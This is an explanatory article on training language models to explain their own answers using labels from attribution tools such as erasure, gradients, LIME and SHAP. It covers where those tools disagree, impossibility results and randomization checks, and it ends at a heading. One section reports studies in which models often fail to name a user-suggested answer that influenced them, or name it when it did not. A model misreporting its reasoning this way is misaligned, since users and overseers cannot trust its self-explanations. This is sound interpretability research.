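# What self-explanations learn when trained on labels from unreliable attribution tools

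## How is a model trained to explain itself with an attribution tool's output?

A large language model can answer a question and then, if asked, give a self-explanation, which is a statement of what led it to the answer. For example, a model that classifies the post "I hate waking up early" as negative might say that it did so because of the word "hate". This explanation sounds right but may be wrong, because the model produces it like any other text, by predicting likely words, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the classification. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train models to give explanations that do match. They run a separate procedure that measures how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer, turn its output into example explanations, and fine-tune the model on them.

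A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. An attribution tool computes these scores. An attribution label is a training target that researchers write from a tool's output or select with the tool's help.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drove the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed the distinction because an explanation can easily have one property without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Training on explanations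 that people wrote encourages explanations of this kind, because the targets record how a person would justify the answer.

Nobody can write correct labels for faithful explanations by hand. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Attribution tools face a similar problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a tool has to find one score per input part from a single prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Removing a part and watching the output does not reliably solve this, because the output may change just because the text with a gap in it is unusual. Researchers know the right answer only when they have planted the decisive rule in a model themselves, which is not the case for ordinary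 models.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of faithfulness, relative to a chosen family of interventions such as deleting words. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how those interventions change the output, and if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. An explanation can therefore be faithful with respect to deletions but unfaithful with respect to another kind of intervention. Jacovi and Goldberg had already asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, arguing that every explanation simplifies the model and that a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation fails.

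### Four kinds of attribution tool

Erasure is the simplest tool, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, are the usual reference for it. The version that matters most here comes from Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Let $x$ be the text, $\hat y$ the model's answer, and $x_{-w}$ the text with the word $w$ blacked out. The influence of $w$ is

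$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}).$$

A word's score is how much the answer's probability drops when the word is removed. "I hate waking up early" is one of the paper's examples, but the probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Word blacked out | Probability of "negative" | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | |
| I | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.55 | 0.42 |
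| waking | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| up | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| early | 0.88 | 0.09 |

"Hate" ranks highest, at 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42. The computation takes six runs of the model, one for the intact text and one for each word.

Gradient methods leave the words in place and nudge them. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, so one can ask how fast the output $f(x)$ changes as each number changes a little:

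$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The score is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in that part of the input. It costs a single backward pass through the network. Its weakness shows when the model is already sure of its answer: the output hardly moves under small nudges, and a decisive word can get a score near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The tool starts from an empty reference input $x'$, for text usually a vector of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

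$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Each part receives a share of the change in output between the reference and the real input, and the shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It hides many random combinations of words, records the output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

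$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi).$$

Here $z$ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which words stay, $x_z$ is the resulting text, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to texts close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated fits. A word's score is its coefficient $\phi_i$ in the simple model that best approximates the real one near the original text.

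Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP is the family of methods that applies them to models. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output, taken over all possible orders of revealing the words. The averaging matters when words duplicate one another. Suppose a post contains both "awful" and "horrible", and either is enough for a confident "negative". Erasure gives each word a score of roughly zero, because removing one leaves the other in place, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them.

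Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of words, which means 32 texts for a five-word post and more than a million for a twenty-word one, so practical versions use only a sample of the subsets. Language models also usually draw their answers at random, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that some of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive then hold only for certain implementations.

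Each of these tools relies on a choice about how to represent a missing word, such as blacking it out, replacing it with a zero vector, or averaging over other texts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and tools that make different assumptions often rank the same words differently.

### Why anyone trains on these labels

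The first reason to train models to explain themselves is that they do it badly without training. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, chat models that are now old, with what they call a self-consistency check. In one session, the model classifies a text and explains its answer, for example by listing the words it needs to tell the sentiment. The experimenters black out those words and submit the altered text in a new session, so that the earlier exchange cannot affect the reply. If the model can no longer classify the text, the explanation passes. The same check works for a counterfactual explanation, in which the model edits the text to reverse its own answer. That explanation passes if the model gives the opposite answer when it classifies the edited text.

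No model passed the check consistently. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists, and the larger Falcon when it blacked out the words itself. The largest Llama 2 gave faithful word lists on only two of four tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general. They suggested that fine-tuning might help, since earlier work had trained a model to assess its own knowledge more accurately. They also noted that a model will pass their check without any access to its own workings if it classifies texts as people do and can predict which words matter to people.

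Newer models still often fail to name information that affected their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming the information their answer depended on. They also asked each question without the suggestion to check whether it had affected the answer. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named it in 71 and 55 percent of those cases, but also in 65 and 23 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

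Running an attribution tool on every answer, instead of relying on what the model says about itself, takes a lot of computing. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that using SHAP to compare an answer with its explanation takes more than four minutes per example. At that rate, the 85,000 answers in their collection would take about 236 days. They used LIME, a faster tool, with 500 altered inputs per attribution, but each question came with one answer and five explanations and so still needed some 3,000 evaluations. A model trained to explain itself needs attribution only for its training data. Doi and colleagues spent about 21 GPU-hours building training sets with their smaller model and 30 with the larger, after which each explanation required generating only a few words.

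How much computation a trained model saves depends on the tool and the text. The posts in one of Doi and colleagues' datasets average thirteen words, so erasure takes about fourteen runs of the model, and someone who can do that many runs has little need for a trained substitute. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a reason besides saving computation, which is that a trained model can explain itself inside the conversation to people who would never open an interpretability tool. They add that in high-stakes settings someone should still check such explanations against more rigorous methods.

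### Three training recipes

Most of this work uses supervised fine-tuning. Researchers show the model a prompt and a target text and adjust its weights so that the target becomes more probable. With $q$ for the prompt and $E$ for the explanation derived from the tool, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_\theta(E \mid q)\big].$$

The loss compares the model's words with the label's words. It falls whenever they come closer, by whatever route the model got there.

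The most direct way to do this is the top-word recipe, which uses the tool's highest-scoring word as the explanation. Doi and colleagues tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 chat models, using three tasks: classifying the sentiment of posts, the topics of news headlines, and whether one sentence follows from another. The model first classifies a text, and erasure then finds the word whose removal most reduces the model's score for that answer. Each training example contains the text, the model's classification, a request for the most important word, and that word as the reply. Only the reply counts towards the training loss. In two variants, the reply is instead the sentence with the top word blacked out, or a counterfactual such as "I love waking up early". The team trained on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from the models' original instruction data to preserve their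 other skills.

Doi and colleagues call these labels "pseudo-faithful", and the term fits because about two in three failed a test on 1,000 posts. When they blacked out the labelled word, the smaller model changed its classification 34 percent of the time and the larger one 30 percent. Blacking out the words the untrained models had named themselves changed the classification only 12 and 13 percent of the time. A top score means only that no other single word scored higher, so removing the word may not change the classification. In the invented example above, "hate" is the top word by a wide margin, but without it the probability of "negative" is still 0.55, so the classification stays the same.

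Longer explanations have no single word to copy, so the preference recipe uses the tool to rank explanations that the model has already written. Admoni and colleagues used this recipe on multiple-choice questions. The model answers a question and writes five explanations. The tool computes how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the text of each explanation. For each explanation, Admoni and colleagues compare the two resulting orderings of the prompt's words by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. They keep the explanation with the highest correlation as "chosen" and the one with the lowest as "rejected".

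This score depends on which prompt words pushed the model towards writing the explanation, not on what the explanation says, so one that names the wrong cause could in principle score well. The chosen explanations are also good only relative to the other candidates. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, with LIME as the tool, the best of five explanations had an average correlation of 0.32 and the worst 0.05.

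Pairs like these call for direct preference optimization (DPO). Training starts from a frozen copy of the model, $p_0$, and widens the gap between the chosen explanation $E^+$ and the rejected one $E^-$, measuring each against the probability it had in the copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(E^+\mid q)}{p_0(E^+\mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(E^-\mid q)}{p_0(E^-\mid q)}\right).$$

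The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce one text, while DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the better text from the worse one. That difference may be the evidence the better text draws on or something incidental, such as its length.

In the removal recipe, a model learns to predict how its own answer would change if part of the input were removed. Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and ran the model they wanted to explain, the target, with and without the hint. They then trained a second model, the explainer, to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. They balanced the examples so that the answer changed in about half of them, which keeps the explainer from doing well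 by always predicting "no change". The target stays frozen during training, so even when the two begin as the same model, the explainer ends up describing a slightly earlier version of itself.

Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to the last line of an ordinary answer. When a model has given the answer that a user or a document suggested, they ask it four more times without the suggestion. If the suggested answer turns up at most once, they label the original answer as influenced by the suggestion. If it turns up three or four times, they use the label "none", and if it turns up twice, they discard the case. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version that rewards the model for disclosing factors that affected its decision.

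A removal label makes a weaker claim than a top-word label. It records only what happened when researchers removed one particular thing from the input, whereas a top-word label names the most important word, and another tool might pick a different one. But Zhou and colleagues count a suggestion as having no influence if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the model did use it that time. Their labels capture how the answer depends on the input, which can differ from how the model computed it.

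### What the model might be learning

Under any of these recipes, successful training shows that the model's explanations have come to match the labels more closely. The model could achieve this by reading its own computation. Li and colleagues call the advantage this would give "privileged access", and they hypothesize that a model trained to explain itself will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain it.

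The model could also learn the tool's systematic errors. In "What an awful, horrible morning", either adjective alone is enough to convey the negative sentiment, so erasure may rate both adjectives low and "morning" highest. With enough labels like this, a model could learn to skip paired adjectives and name the noun, regardless of which words determined its answer.

The model could also learn which words the labels usually name. For "I hate waking up early", this habit would produce "hate", and so would honest self-inspection or a perfect copy of the tool. For "I hate that this concert has to end", the habit would still produce "hate", even if the model classified the sentence as positive because of "concert". A model trained on attribution labels could be using any of these methods or a mixture of them.

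## How far do attribution tools disagree, and does disagreement show error?

Anyone who trains a model on attribution labels has to choose a tool, and another tool would often have produced different labels. If the tools disagree because some of them are wrong, some of the labels are wrong. But tools can also disagree because they measure different things. In that case, a label may correctly measure something other than what the question in the training prompt is about.

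### How often the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution tools at work, and 21 of them (84 percent) had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since LIME's scores are coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP's are shares of a probability. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

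Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring features under two tools, feature agreement is the share they have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one tool's top three words are "hate, early, waking" and another's are "hate, waking, I", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both tools give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. The other two measures compare whole orderings, one by Spearman's rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both tools put in the same order.

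Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six tools: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The eight models worked on four datasets covering criminal risk scores, credit applications, news items and photographs. For the news items, they compared the top eleven words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of tools, but this measure is strict, and two random orderings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. On feature agreement, random orderings would score 0.25, while agreement between plain gradients and gradients times input reached 0.61. LIME's rank correlations with the other tools ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, and SHAP's from about 0.2 to 0.4.

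Disagreement depended heavily on the data. On the criminal risk scores, which use only seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of tools ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite tool, or did not know what to do.

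The news classifier in that work was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Their model sorts medical abstracts by type of disease. They compared five tools in pairs, taking each tool's twenty highest-scoring tokens and dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.27, which means eight or nine shared tokens if each list contains twenty different ones. The lowest value, between LIME and erasure on one abstract, was 0.036.

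That average covers only five abstracts, one per disease category, each chosen because it contained clear medical terms. Agreement was lowest on the "general pathology" abstract, where no token appeared in all five lists. The model classifies only 6 percent of abstracts in that category correctly, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that tools agree more when the model performs better. This is plausible, but one abstract per category is too few to show it.

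These models only classify text, whereas the models that researchers train to explain themselves also generate it. Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on generative models, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares three tools on 60 failures of such models. The second comparison tests whether altering the highest-scoring tokens fixes the failure, rather than counting the words that tools share. Two of the tools trace relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer. Altering the tokens they scored highest fixed all 60 failures and took about two tokens on average, while using plain gradients to choose the tokens left some failures unfixed. Two tools could both pass this test by picking different words, if altering either word would fix the failure.

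### Two words that do the same job

Tools differ in how they treat words that duplicate one another, and an example with exact numbers shows what this does to a top-word label. Suppose a classifier reads "What an awful, terrible morning" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if it sees "awful", "terrible" or both, and 0.50 if it sees neither. Let $a$ be 1 if "awful" is present and 0 if not, and let $b$ do the same for "terrible". Then

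$$f(a,b) = 0.5 + 0.45\,(a + b - ab).$$

Both erasure scores are 0, because erasing either word leaves the probability at 0.95. Each word adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are the average, 0.225.

Gradients split in a similar way. The gradient for "awful" is $0.45(1-b)$, which is 0 at the actual text, where $b = 1$. Integrated Gradients starts from a text with neither word and raises $a$ and $b$ together, so each word gets

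$$\int_0^1 0.45\,(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.225.$$

All four results come from the same expression, $0.45(1-b)$, which gives the effect of "awful" when "terrible" is present at level $b$. Erasure and the plain gradient evaluate it only where "terrible" is fully present. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients average it over cases where "terrible" is partly or wholly missing. LIME falls between these two groups. With no penalty on complicated fits, it gives 0.225 if all altered texts count equally, and its result shrinks as it gives more weight to texts close to the original.

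Suppose a researcher wants a label that names the most important word. "Awful" and "terrible" tie under all of these tools, so the choice between them depends on something unrelated to the model, such as which word comes first or how the computer rounds. If "morning" also adds 0.01 to the probability whatever else is present, it becomes the top word under erasure and plain gradients, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients still rank the two adjectives first. A one-word label cannot express the accurate explanation, which is that either adjective was enough.

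Random tie-breaking would spread the labels over both adjectives, but if a tool always picked the earlier word, the model could learn a rule about word order instead. Near-ties cause the same problem, so this matters even if exact ties are rare. Redundant words may explain some of the labels that failed Doi and colleagues' test.

### Tools that measure different things

In the example, erasure and Shapley values disagree and neither has made a mistake. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement between tools is of this kind. They trained a network on data generated by a known formula,

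$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_2$ has an average of 2. Take a case where $X_2$ is exactly 2, and suppose the network has learned the formula well. The gradient for $X_2$ is 1, because the output rises by one unit for each unit of $X_2$. Gradient times input gives 2, which is how much $X_2$ adds to the total. Integrated Gradients gives 2 if the reference value is zero, but 0 if the reference is the average case, because this case has an average $X_2$. The same feature can therefore look important or irrelevant, depending on what one compares it with.

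Koenen and Wright sort the tools into four groups by what they measure. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Gradient times input and some related tools measure contributions against a fixed reference, usually zero, that the user may not know about. Integrated Gradients uses a reference that the user picks, and Shapley-based tools use an average prediction.

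They also repeated part of Krishna and colleagues' comparison on the criminal risk data. The tools again ranked the features differently for individual defendants. But except for the tools based on plain gradients, the tools' scores for any one feature tended to rise and fall together across defendants. This fits their account, since moving the reference shifts a feature's scores up or down, which changes its rank but little else. The result is less reassuring for anyone who trains on top-word labels, because those labels record rank within a single text.

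Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for deciding whether two tools really disagree. The first is to check that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or word pieces. The second is to check that they represent missing features in the same way and use the same reference. The third is to rerun each tool with more computation to see how much of the difference comes from approximation. The fourth is to report a disagreement only if a difference remains. By that standard, we learn little from comparing plain gradients with SHAP, because they compute different quantities. Krishna and colleagues addressed approximation by running the sampling tools until their scores settled or with many more samples than usual, but most of their comparisons would fail the check on references.

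In a model that generates text, one more choice is how to treat the words the model has already written. When it writes the tenth word of an answer, its input includes the first nine, and a tool may give those nine most of the credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as though they showed which parts of the prompt mattered. If the model writes "Paris is the capital of" and then "France", a high score for "capital" is weak evidence of which words in the user's question led to the sentence.

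Two groups could also both report using Integrated Gradients on the same model and get different labels, because the tool can be run in different ways. Some large models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can change abruptly as the input changes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* reports that when Integrated Gradients recomputes this choice at every step from the reference to the real input, its scores no longer add up to the change in output as they should. Holding the choice fixed brings their sum much closer to that change.

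If we treat every disagreement between attribution tools as a sign that they measure different things, no tool can ever be wrong. A researcher still needs to know whether a score measures the property of the model they are interested in.

### What complete and linear tools cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many purposes some of the best-known tools do not. Their theorem covers tools that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A tool is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs $\mu$:

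$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Linearity concerns models that treat every feature separately, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For such a model, a linear tool gives feature $j$ the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together the two properties force the score to be

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f_j(X_j)].$$

This formula does not depend on whether $f_j$ is rising or falling at $x_j$. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give an applicant a 60 percent chance of approval and an average of 40 percent over the reference applicants. Income gets a score of 0.20 in each, but a small raise could improve the applicant's chances under one model and reduce them under the other. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which model is which.

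The general proof works in the same way. Pick any behaviour near the input and any score, and one can construct a model with both by adjusting what it does far away, where some of the reference inputs lie. This requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider a user who looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

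$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked how well each tool's attributions showed whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every tool was close to guessing.

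The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not show that disagreement between tools is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof. In the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct, every complete and linear tool gives the feature in question the same score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree perfectly while the user still has to guess how the model uses that feature. Neither agreement nor disagreement between tools is enough to establish whether a label is correct.

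Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for inputs that vary continuously. They expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word has only two, present or absent. The two-word example still has much the same problem. The table compares three models that all give the full text 0.95.

| Model | One adjective | Neither | Shapley score, each | Erasure score, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
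| Either adjective is enough | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Each adjective adds its own part | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Both adjectives are ignored | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients can distinguish the first model from the second here, although removing one adjective matters only in the second. Erasure distinguishes those two, but it cannot distinguish the first model, which relies on the adjectives, from a third that ignores them. A researcher could tell which of the three a model was by running it on all four versions of the text.

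Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model on many altered inputs, once the user has decided exactly what they want to know. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, running the model about 20,000 times detects a dependence more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. The removal recipe avoids most of this computation because it tests only one chosen part of the input.

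Tools can also agree on a feature that looks irrelevant to people. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses proofs that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients all give credit to suppressor variables, which on their own have no statistical relation to the correct answer. For example, one sensor might record temperature plus electrical interference, and another only the interference. A model can subtract the second reading from the first to get the temperature, so it uses the second sensor even though that sensor alone carries no information about temperature. A tool that credits the second sensor describes the model correctly, but a person writing the explanation by hand would probably leave it out.

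### Habits that a model could learn

Whether the differences between tools follow a pattern matters for training, because a model can imitate regular errors more easily than scattered ones. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found such patterns in the kinds of word that tools rank highly. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and looked at the four highest-scoring tokens under each of six tools. For Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and a combination of the two, about a tenth of those tokens were punctuation marks. Plain gradients, LIME and SHAP showed no preference for punctuation, and the kinds of word they ranked highly were closer to those that human annotators marked.

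Nearly every sentence ended in a full stop, so a full stop could hardly help the model tell the answers apart. Kamp and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference for full stops comes from the tools. They suggest that some tools may find roughly the right place in a sentence but miss the exact word.

Kamp and colleagues' results for short phrases such as "the ships" support this. They took 1,963 phrases, each a determiner (such as "the" or "a") and a noun, that both plain gradients and gradient times input had picked out. Plain gradients ranked the noun among the top four tokens in 99 percent of them. In almost half of those cases, gradient times input had picked the determiner. When they counted two tools as agreeing if both picked any word from the same phrase, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means full overlap. Chance would give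 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, so the gain is modest but not explained by chance alone. Matching by phrase would also do little for a label that names only the top word, since "because of the word 'the'" is a poor explanation even when the tool has found the right phrase.

A stricter test is to explain models trained on data with nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two transformers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of twenty tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas in random order. Since no token or position could predict the label, they reasoned that an unbiased tool would pick every token and every position about equally often as the most important. For every combination of model, tool and dataset, the choices showed more of a pattern than chance would explain. With ModernBERT, plain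 gradients strongly favoured the beginning of the full-stop-and-comma sequences, while Integrated Gradients spread its choices more evenly across positions but picked full stops more often than commas.

They trained each model ten times from different random starting points, and the preferences changed between runs. They found that the tool that differed most from the others usually had the strongest preferences, and suggest that an outlying tool deserves more suspicion. Part of that result may be arithmetic, because if most tools spread their choices fairly evenly, the one furthest from the group will tend to have the least even choices.

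The experiment is strong evidence that the choices are regular, but weaker evidence that the tools cause the regularity. A network trained on random labels may actually respond more to the first token than to the others. Kamp and colleagues point out that different tools show different preferences on the same network, so the network cannot be the only cause. But plain gradients and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so their results could differ on the same network even if both were correct.

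For training, the source of a habit matters less than whether it can be predicted from the text alone. The text is enough to identify the first word or a determiner, so a model could learn to name such words without using information about its own computation. This can happen even if the habit changes between training runs, because researchers usually take all the labels in a training set from one model and one tool, and the habit stays the same within that set.

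## Do the tools' outputs change when the model's weights are randomized?

An attribution tool's scores could depend so heavily on the tool's own biases that they would be almost the same for a trained model as for an untrained one. Researchers can test for this by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and running the tool again.

### Two ways to scramble a model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks of this kind for image classifiers. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. After each step, they ran the tool on the same image and compared its scores with those for the intact network. Inception v3, their main network for photographs, took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomized one layer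 at a time and left the others as trained, to see how much the scores depended on that layer.

The second check trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a seven may carry the label "two". Training continues until the network has memorized more than 95 percent of these labels, although it can only guess on new images. The check then compares the tool's output for this network with its output for one trained on the correct labels. If a tool highlighted the same parts of a CT scan whether the network had learned correct or random diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

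Adebayo and colleagues compared outputs using four measures. Two were Spearman's rank correlation, computed with and without the scores' plus and minus signs. The other two were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on histograms of gradients (HOG), which compares the edges in two images. Comparing a tool's real output with random noise gave values within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

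Plain gradients passed both checks, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures for the trained network and for one with completely random weights. The pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

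Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on the measure. With signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without signs it stayed high, and a bird in the photograph remained recognizable in the scores. A linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ shows why. Its gradient for pixel $i$ is just the weight $w_i$, while Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zero, gives

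$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i x_i.$$

A black pixel has $x_i = 0$, so it scores zero whatever the weight, while a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. Randomizing the weights scrambles the signs of the scores but leaves the outline of the picture visible.

### What a failure means for training labels

Let $T(x, \theta)$ be the label that a tool produces for the text $x$ and a model with weights $\theta$. If the tool ignores the weights completely, then for any random weights $\theta'$

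$$T(x,\theta) = T(x,\theta') = g(x).$$

If a tool's output stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, its labels are a function $g$ of the text, and perhaps of the model's architecture. One model might classify "I hate that this concert has to end" as positive because of "concert", and another as negative because of "hate", but the tool would give both the same attribution label. A model fine-tuned on these labels learns to compute $g$. It learns nothing about its own weights, no matter how many labels it trains on or how well it fits them.

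A partial failure is more likely in practice. Suppose the tool picks the same top word for the trained and randomized versions of a model in 80 percent of texts. Someone without access to the trained weights could then predict 80 percent of the labels by running the tool on the randomized version. A model that matched 80 percent of the labels on new texts would therefore not have shown any knowledge of its own computation. The same reasoning applies to input-only baselines, which predict the labels from the text alone.

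For top-word labels, the relevant measure is therefore how often the top word stays the same after randomization, and measures of overall similarity can be a poor guide to this. Suppose a tool gives three words the scores 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for a trained model, and 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for a random one. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.99, where 1 means the lists are proportional, but the top word has changed and the rank correlation is −0.5.

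Two recent papers on image models report real cases like this. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomizes a transformer with a built-in method for producing importance scores for image patches. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG16, an older image network, and tests SplitLRP, a tool that traces relevance backwards through the layers. The table compares their results with those for Integrated Gradients.

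| Tool | Suggests little change | Suggests a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on Inception v3 | Rank correlation without signs: high | Rank correlation with signs: about 0 |
| Built-in scores of the transformer | Cosine similarity: 0.963 | Overlap of the top 10 percent of patches: 0.109 (chance: 0.10) |
| SplitLRP on VGG16 | Rank correlation: about 1.00 | SSIM: 0.45 to 0.56 |

Randomizing the weights almost completely changed which patches the transformer's built-in scores rank highest, but a researcher who had only the cosine similarity would reject those scores as insensitive.

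### Failing for reasons other than the tool

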